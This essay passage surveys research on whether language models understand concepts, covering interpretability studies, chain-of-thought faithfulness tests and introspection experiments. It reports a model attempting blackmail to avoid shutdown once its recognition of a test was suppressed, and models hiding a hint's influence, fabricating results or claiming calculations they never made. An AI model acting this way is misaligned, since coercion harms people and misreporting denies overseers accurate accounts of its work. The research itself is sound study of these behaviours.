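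They also suggest a way to measure teaching. A student takes a test, talks to the teacher, and then takes a second test with different questions on the same material. The improvement shows how much the student learned from the teacher. They had a machine teacher in mind, but an examiner could also make the machine the student and give it an explanation between the two tests. The first test would show what the machine already knew, and its improvement on the second would measure fairly directly whether it understood the explanation.

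### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that language models can explain concepts they cannot apply. They named the failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

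Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The "potemkin rate" is the share of further questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification questions, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled this share so that guessing scores 1. Their published rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the classification answers were wrong.

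| Task | Published rate | Answers actually wrong | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: is this an example of the concept? | 0.55 | 28% | DeepSeek-R1, 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Generate: write an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% | Claude-3.5, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit: change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% | Claude-3.5, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

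These averages combine subjects with very different results. About 80 per cent of the editing answers came from game theory, so the 40 per cent for editing mostly reflects answers about payoff tables. In the generating task, each model wrote only one example per concept, so its score in any one subject depends on about ten answers.

A correct definition may be too easy a test, and a teacher would also want to see a few correct uses. Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by considering only concepts that a model had defined correctly and for which it had also classified several examples correctly. The models were only modestly more likely to classify all of the next ten examples correctly. But this is a strict standard, since a model that classifies 95 per cent of examples correctly would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time.

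### Whether tests made for people work on machines

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a fairly small number of ways, and an examiner can choose questions that detect all of them. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

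Formally, let X be all pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each piece valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S is f*. A person who answers every question in S correctly therefore understands the concept. But a model may have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on all of S and is wrong elsewhere, in which case its correct answers are not evidence that it understands the concept.

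Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that tests made for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the same ways people do. This is a little too strong, because a test would still work on a model with very strange misunderstandings if every one of them led to a wrong answer on the keystone. But an examiner who wants to use a human test on a model needs some reason to believe that they would, and a long history of using the test on people doesn't provide one.

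Tests designed for people can go wrong when used on language models, as one psychology experiment shows. In the experiment, someone either does a participant a small favour or doesn't, and then makes a demanding request, to see whether people return favours. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that when language models took part, each playing a character, agreeable characters always complied and disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not there had been a favour. The experiment measured the character described in the instructions and revealed nothing about returning favours.

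### Mistakes in execution, and mistakes people make

Some of the generating tasks needed a lot of calculation, so a model could understand the concept and still get the numbers wrong. For example, a model might have to invent a two-player game in which the first player, in equilibrium, picks Action 1 with probability 0.3. These probabilities must leave her opponent indifferent between his two options. If his first option gives him a payoff 7 higher than his second when she picks Action 1, it must give him a payoff 3 lower when she picks Action 2, because 0.3 × 7 = 0.7 × 3.

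The results for individual models support this objection. Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, yet it classified 82 per cent of the game theory examples correctly, its best classification result in any subject. It seems to have recognised the concepts without being able to build examples to order. The GPT-4o rhyme can be read the same way, since the model afterwards identified its word as wrong.

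A yes-or-no question leaves less room for slips of this kind, so the 28 per cent error rate for classification is harder to attribute to them. Some of the errors may come from the answer key. For the psychological biases, models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. A fourth psychologist would probably have disagreed with some of those labels. Claude-3.5 disagreed with them 31 per cent of the time, although other experts found no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the same biases.

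In longer tasks, errors of understanding can be hard to separate from errors of skill. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of physics papers, found that an agent often showed a strong grasp of the method and wrote complete code that gave the wrong numbers. Some of the mistakes were numerical, but others were conceptual, and those are failures of understanding even if they appear only in the code. The agents also sometimes made up plausible results they had never computed, which is more a failure of honesty than of understanding or skill.

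The other common reply is that people do the same thing. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams and cannot apply them. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish that a person understands a concept either. The post gives no data on how often this happens, and Mancoridis and colleagues report no human scores on their tasks, only examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models' 20 to 30 per cent error rate. That range is too low because the author halved all the published rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rates.

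I think the reply is right about people but does little to defend the models. If people can also recite what they don't understand, then a correct definition is even weaker evidence of understanding, whoever gives it.

Human scores would also show when a test is unreasonably hard. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 altered definitions that every tested model accepted as correct. One defined a "conversational" system as one in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", omitting the original words "between the user and the system". The paper acknowledges that people would find such omissions hard to notice.

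### Whether the gap has shrunk

A search in October 2026 found no rerun of the Potemkin tests on that year's models. The original paper included some early reasoning models, which use a chain of thought. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate conversation which were which. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

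Reasoning did not help as clearly in a more general test. A model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions to which it had added a subtle mistake. Claude, for example, correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Overall, about 31 per cent of the grades were wrong. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, made more grading errors than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't (25 per cent against 19). So a model can become more consistent about its own examples without getting better at grading answers to new questions.

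Newer studies use other tasks, and their results vary with task length. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) separates questions that need recall from questions that apply an idea. In the high-school material on forces, models answered about 97 per cent of both types correctly. On energy, they answered 99 per cent of the recall questions and 93 per cent of the applied ones correctly. Hardly any gap between the two is left to measure at this level, and the benchmark classes more than half of the questions in both areas as trivial.

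The gap was much larger in a simulated market where sellers compete over location. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested whether two small models from 2025 could describe a correct strategy and whether they then followed it. According to the paper, the newer model, GPT-5-mini, closed the gap in one condition because it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9 per cent of cases. But these were often different cases. The published percentages imply that, across all conditions, GPT-4.1-mini carried out only 1 of the 37 correct strategies it described. GPT-5-mini did better, but still carried out only 8 of 36.

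*InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply the rules of famous investors, also reports that the strongest current models show a gap between knowing the rules and applying them. Together, these studies suggest that the gap has nearly closed for short textbook questions but remains when a model has to follow an explanation through many steps. None of them shows how much of the original Potemkin gap is left.

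A Chinese picture-puzzle test compares finding an explanation with following one. To solve a puzzle, a model may have to get from a picture of a monk to the wooden fish that monks strike when chanting, and from there to the word "wood". According to *Can MLLMs Decode the Creative Leap?* (2026), all ten tested models failed one puzzle in every form that required them to find the answer. When given the answer, the strongest models correctly reconstructed how the pictures led to it.

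### What correct answers leave open

A model may answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data. This probably affects definitions most, since thousands of web pages define a haiku, while Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Models may therefore define concepts better than they classify examples partly because the definitions are more familiar. The researchers also published their data in 2025, so a 2026 model that did well on the same questions might have understood the concepts or trained on the answers.

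An examiner can avoid this by inventing the material. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) gives models a large collection of abstract rules that don't follow common sense. To answer a question, a model must find the few relevant rules and apply them over several steps. But following an arbitrary rule is different from understanding why something is true, so a test of explanatory understanding would also need invented causes.

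Even when a test uses new material, correct answers don't show how a model reached them. A model that relies on the rule "heavier things move more slowly" will correctly answer that a heavier weight bounces more slowly on a spring. An examiner can expose this shortcut by asking about a pendulum, whose period stays the same when the weight at the end is doubled. But the examiner has to think of the shortcut before writing such a question, and a model may use one that would never occur to a person.

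Barman and colleagues argue that how a system reaches its answers doesn't matter. They say that understanding might work differently in machines, and that teachers judge students by their answers without inspecting their brains. But if Mancoridis and colleagues are right, teachers can do this only because they already know a lot about how students go wrong. Nobody knows as much about language models, so an examiner has more reason to look inside the network than a teacher has to look inside a student's brain.

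## Evidence from inside neural networks

Researchers can record every number a neural network computes, run it again with one of them changed, and see how the answer is affected. Neuroscientists can't do this with a whole brain. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of these computations, can sometimes show whether a network has learned a general rule or gets the same answers by memory or shortcut.

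### Reading and altering a network

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis that networks represent things as directions in this space, so that a point further along the "furry" direction represents something more strongly as furry.

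One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the activation. A linear probe calculates w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a direction and b is a constant, and predicts that the fact is true if the result is positive. A successful probe shows that the information is in the activation, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a program written to detect jet streams could find them in the winds of a climate simulation even if the simulation has no variable for them.

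To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on that direction. They can push the activation along it (steering), remove that part of the activation (ablation), or swap it for another direction. Interventions give better evidence than a probe, for the same reason Woodward gives for using them to test causes. If an earlier part of the network produces both the direction and the answer, a probe will succeed even though changing the direction doesn't change the answer. Interventions can also mislead, since a very large push may put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

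Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use evidence of both kinds to argue that language models have three tiers of understanding. They take understanding to be seeing connections. In the first tier, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing under one concept. In the second, it connects concepts into facts about the world and tracks those facts as they change. In the third, it connects many facts through one principle, which is close to Kitcher's view that explanation is unification.

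### Concepts

Their main example of the first tier comes from a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. A network can store more concepts than a layer has numbers by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly, so a single number rarely stands for one concept. To separate the directions, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. People or other AI systems then label each direction by looking at the text that activates it most.

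One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to pictures of it, and to indirect descriptions. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, so it wasn't a direction for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

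This shows that the direction affects what the model writes, though setting it to ten times its maximum puts the model in an unnatural state, which makes the result harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are also disputed. According to one paper that Beckmann and Queloz cite, they can produce interpretable directions even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. And even if the model has a concept of the bridge, recognising the bridge under many descriptions requires much less than understanding why it stays up.

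### Tracking an Othello board

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the current colour of any disc. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on such lists, with no board or rules provided. It learned to produce legal moves, even in the quarter of possible lines of play that the researchers had withheld from its training.

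Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white did badly, though a more complicated probe could read the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Later that year, the mechanistic interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc switches between these categories from one turn to the next, so no fixed direction in the network's activations had fitted "black" well.

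The best evidence came from altering this internal board. When the researchers erased a disc on it or changed the disc's colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. The list of moves it had received had not changed, so the internal board must have affected its choice.

Another finding is weaker because nobody has tested it in this way. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probes' directions and found that neighbouring squares had neighbouring directions, roughly matching the layout of the board. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the network uses this layout, and that Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of the layout even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves.

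Critics doubt that the network has a single model of the game. Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that it relies on many local rules. For example, one rule updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common near the end, such as those at the edge. Nanda and colleagues had noticed that the network relied less on its internal board in the last few moves, perhaps because a shortcut was enough by then.

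These findings are compatible, because a network can keep one record of the board and update it with a large collection of narrow rules. But relying on narrow rules would limit the network's explanatory understanding. Someone who understands how discs change colour could play on a ten-by-ten board, or say what would happen if only diagonal lines counted. Rules tied to particular squares would be little help with either task. Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks, which often got the board wrong but its legal moves right, had a similar limitation.

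### Addition on a circle

The best example of the third tier is a network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn and 13 more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

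Nobody had given the network a method of addition. By examining its weights, the researchers found that it represents numbers as rotations:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus (113) and k is a whole number, called the frequency. Counting from 0 to P takes the point round the circle exactly k times.
2. It combines the two rotations using the identities
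   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network never has to subtract 113, because adding 113 to a number turns the point through k full circles, back to where it started.

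A smaller clock makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Take P = 7 and k = 1, so that each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, and add 5 and 4. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of the number 2, which is right, since 9 − 7 = 2. The scores are:

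| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to tell them apart reliably. The network solves this by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

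Nanda and colleagues checked this unusually complete account by both examining and altering the network. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on unseen addition problems. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

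They also used the account to find out what happens before the jump. The network first memorises the training sums, then gradually builds the rotation method while the memorised answers are still there. The jump comes in a third phase, when the network loses the memorised answers. It loses them because training includes weight decay, a penalty for large weights, and keeping thousands of separate answers alongside one compact method increases that penalty. Without such a penalty, the network didn't generalise.

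Later work found related methods elsewhere. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a network trained on modular multiplication learned to turn it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so the network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵ = 5. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with mathematics suited to addition, found every frequency in use, and thought the method was much less orderly than this. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they probed for black and white discs. If researchers can't find a simple structure in a network, they may be describing it in the wrong terms.

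Neural networks can also give the same answers through different internal mechanisms, so an examiner who saw only the answers could not tell them apart. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

### A method or an explanation?

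Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It connects thousands of facts through one principle, the principle is true, and the network can apply it to sums that were not in its training data. This is a serious argument on Kitcher's account of explanation, because the network has replaced a long list of separate sums with a single pattern that produces all of them.

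The network does less well with what-if questions. It can compute what the answer would be if a were 56 instead of 55, but not if the clock had 109 hours instead of 113, because 113 is built into its frequencies. A student who understood why the rotations work would only have to change one number. The network also has no way to consider why its method gives the right answer. Its weights conform to the trigonometric identities, but that doesn't show understanding, since a slide rule conforms to the laws of logarithms without understanding them.

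The slide rule comparison is a little unfair, because an engineer designed the slide rule, while the network learned its method from examples. That method of addition is a real discovery of some kind, but the explanation of why it works is in Nanda and colleagues' paper.

Large language models also rarely have a single clean method for a task. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one path that estimates a total of about 92, another that finds the last two digits are 95, and another that finds the last digit is 5. When asked how it added the numbers, however, it describes the method taught at school. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which good circuits run alongside shortcuts and memorised text. For example, researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other circuits that respond to whether the statements sound plausible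 can outweigh it. So finding a good circuit in a model doesn't guarantee that the model will rely on it next time. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models have some understanding, but for this reason they think we shouldn't trust a model as we would a person who showed the same abilities.

### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which internal representations a large model can report and reason with. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain does most of its work in separate processes that we can't report, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many processes can use.

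The Jacobian lens finds the directions in a model's activations that would make the model more likely to say a given word. For each layer, it uses a matrix J that describes how a tiny change in the activation h at one position would change the model's final internal state there and at later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. If W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each word, then WJh scores each word by how strongly h disposes the model to say it, now or later. Because J is an average over many texts, the lens picks out what the model could put into words in general, whether or not it does so in the present text.

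In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step, swaps of this kind changed the answer to the one that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

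They also tested whether these directions affect the answer more than others that carry the same information. They built a representation of each unstated step without using the lens, and split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions. This comparison is more convincing than the spider example, which shows only that the lens directions have some effect.

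A model can also hold the same information in a form that it uses but doesn't reason with. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model, it named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the most active lens directions, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it got almost no questions right if they involved an unstated step. Suppression harmed its answers to maths problems much less when it wrote out its working.

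If the swapped directions are available for many purposes, swapping "France" for "China" should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. It did in the example Gurnee and colleagues give. But over 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first only 76 times, or 101 times when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of numbers worst. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the directions for the number words may not match the ones it calculates with.

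The study matters for safety because a model's internal state may include things its answers leave out. In a fictional test, Sonnet 4.5 found compromising emails about an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

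Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. They don't claim that the models reproduce the whole structure that the theory ascribes to the brain, or that all strategic reasoning passes through the workspace. A bad plan that had become automatic might therefore not appear there. The lens can identify only concepts whose name is a single token in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

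### How and why

The spider experiment comes closer to an explanation than the addition circuit does. The model answered "8" because it had represented a spider, and it answered differently when the researchers changed that representation. But the lens lists active concepts without showing how the model relates them. If it listed "pole", "shadow", "tall" and "long", we couldn't tell whether the model represented the pole's height as explaining the shadow's length or the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may organise its concepts in ways the lens cannot detect.

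We credit a physicist with understanding because of what she can do with an explanation, and we can judge machines by the same standard. One can object to Beckmann and Queloz that evidence from inside a network shows how it does a task, and that no amount of such evidence would show that it grasps why anything is so. This is right about any single mechanism. But if it were a reason to deny understanding altogether, it would apply equally to people, since a complete map of the physicist's neurons would also show only how she reaches her answers.

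Evidence from inside a network is therefore most useful when combined with what-if questions. Suppose a model correctly answers new questions about flagpoles, and researchers find an internal state that represents the shadow as depending on the pole. If they reversed that dependence and all the model's answers changed to match, it would be hard to argue that the model had only memorised phrases about flagpoles. The Othello experiments did something similar for the positions of discs, and the spider experiment did it for a single fact, but none of these experiments did it for an explanation.

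## Experiments on whether models can explain their own behaviour

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, described the school method. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had instead used two parallel paths.

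One path estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and a memorised rule gives 5 as the last digit of the total. The network combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The part of the network that applies the memorised rule is also active in texts that don't mention addition. One example refers to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, and the model has to predict the year of publication (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the rule for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. They also traced the original sum when it came up in conversation, rather than as a bare equation, and found the same two paths.

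The model's self-explanation is unfaithful because it doesn't match this process, although it is partly right, since both accounts use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the two accounts imply different answers if an experimenter alters only the last-digit rule, so that the network behaves as if the final digits were 1 and 2. If the network used the school method, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 83. If it used the two paths, it would answer 93, the closest number to 92 that ends in 3. A self-explanation is a claim about how the model works, so one can test it with Woodward's what-if questions, like any other explanation.

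The researchers' account is also incomplete. They studied a simplified copy of the network, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They can't rule out a carrying step they couldn't see, though the paths they found produce the right answer without one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to learn to do sums "in its head" without any such text to follow. Nothing in this training makes the model's explanation match its method. The school method would also be an incorrect explanation of how some other models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix and add by a "Clock" method, which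 resembles the rotations that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network.

### Reasoning before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, so it is more likely to be faithful. Lindsey and colleagues compared one faithful chain of thought with two unfaithful ones.

In the faithful case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the researchers could see it doing so internally. In the other two cases it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Once, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. The other time, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote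 that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine first. (The cosine is really about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.)

The researchers then varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always arrived at the suggested answer, but in the square root problem, it always found that the square root of 64 is 8. This kind of test doesn't require seeing inside the network, so anyone can run it thousands of times on any model.

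### Planting a hint

The usual version of the test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. If the model switches to C, read its reasoning to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the proportion of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to C because of the professor's hint but its reasoning gives only a chemical argument for C, that reasoning is not a faithful account of why it chose C.

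Young (2026) describes the early results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased their questions, for example by adding an answer from a supposed expert. The models shifted their answers towards the bias without mentioning it in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

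These rates are low, but older kinds of model did worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mentioned the planted cue more often than seven models without special training in reasoning, which rarely mentioned it.

Young then ran Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a later model than R1. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9 per cent of those that appealed to an authority's opinion.

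Other researchers have found even larger differences between hints. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A supervisor would prefer this to the reverse, but it means that a faithfulness rate measured on one set of hints is weak evidence of how the same model will treat others.

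The measured rates also depend on the scoring method. In these studies, the judges that decide whether a passage acknowledges a hint are mostly other language models. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, warns that changing the scoring method alone can shift a measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. The 50-point gap between the best and worst of the 12 models is larger than that, but smaller gaps between models or studies may not reflect real differences.

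That second paper uses the same questions and models to compare the reasoning with the answer the user sees. For 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint, it searches both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

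A supervisor who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the signs that a hint influenced the model. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words, but 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best faithfulness rate in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer 92.5 per cent of the time.

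Young's title claims somewhat more than this. A final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning involves a hint. Some of the search words, such as "pattern" and "source", can also appear for other reasons. A model that was going to get a question wrong anyway would choose the hinted answer about one time in three by luck, and would then have no influence to report.

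The word search helps explain what the faithfulness rates measure. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the reasoning mentioned it in 97.5 per cent of cases, yet the judge in the first study found only 53.9 per cent of the reasoning on such hints faithful. The two studies used different instruments, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a model can easily mention a professor's view, go through the options, and present C as its own conclusion. Someone reading that reasoning would know that the model saw the hint, but not that the hint decided the answer.

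It is also unclear whether longer reasoning is more faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found unfaithful chains of thought to be longer than faithful ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* compares the same model's faithful and unfaithful responses to the same prompt, and finds the unfaithful one shorter in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. The second comparison is fairer because harder questions may produce both longer reasoning and more reliance on hints.

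Even a perfect score on a hint test would leave much of a chain of thought unverified, because the experimenter checks only for the influence they planted. The model might faithfully report the professor's hint and still claim to have carried a 1 in an addition when it had not.

### Noticing an inserted concept

If a user asks a model what it is thinking about, the reply may be accurate or invented, and the user can't tell which from conversation alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) avoids this problem by setting the right answer in advance. The experimenter uses steering to insert a known concept, such as "volcano", into the model and asks whether it notices anything. If the word appears nowhere in the conversation, a model that names the concept must have got it from its own internal state.

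Lindsey found that models can sometimes notice an inserted concept and correctly identify it. Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, puts the success rate at only about 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, even with the best choice of layer and strength. Lindsey also found that models can, to some extent, recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from text they have read.

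A low success rate is still informative if the model rarely claims to notice a concept that isn't there. A follow-up study by Macar, Yang and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, reports moderate detection rates across many prompts with no false alarms. Suppose an experimenter inserts a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model notices 20 per cent of the insertions and never raises a false alarm. The model will report 10 insertions, all of them real. The experimenter could rely on those reports, but could conclude very little when the model reports nothing, because 40 of those 90 trials also contain an insertion.

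Macar and colleagues also found that detection was best when the model played the assistant character its developers had trained it to play. They infer that the ability comes largely from this later training rather than from learning to predict text.

The models may detect less than they first seem to. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably identify what. When they can't identify it, they make up a common, concrete concept, such as "apple". They also need less text to detect an insertion than to name the right concept.

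That is a real ability, since the model's report depends on its internal state, but it is closer to detecting a disturbance than to explaining behaviour. To explain why it recommended a drug, for example, a model would have to identify which of its internal states led to the recommendation. Detecting that one of them was unusual would hardly help. The insertions are also artificial. A model might detect a disturbance that never occurs in normal use and still be unable to explain how it adds 36 and 59.

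### Training models to report on themselves

Developers could try to train this ability instead of waiting for it to emerge. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes doing so with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. After training, the model correctly wrote, "I detect an injected thought about volcano," about an insertion that was not used in training, so it had learned more than a list of insertions and the right words for each. The paper concludes that developers can directly train at least one component of introspection.

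It is harder to show that a model explains itself better than another model could. One test is to give a second model the same conversation and ask it to explain the first model's behaviour. In the volcano case, the second model could only guess, because nothing in the text mentions volcanoes, so the first model's correct report must draw on information that an outside reader doesn't have. In the case of 36 + 59, the second model would probably also say that the first had carried the 1, so the first model's account isn't evidence of special access to its own workings.

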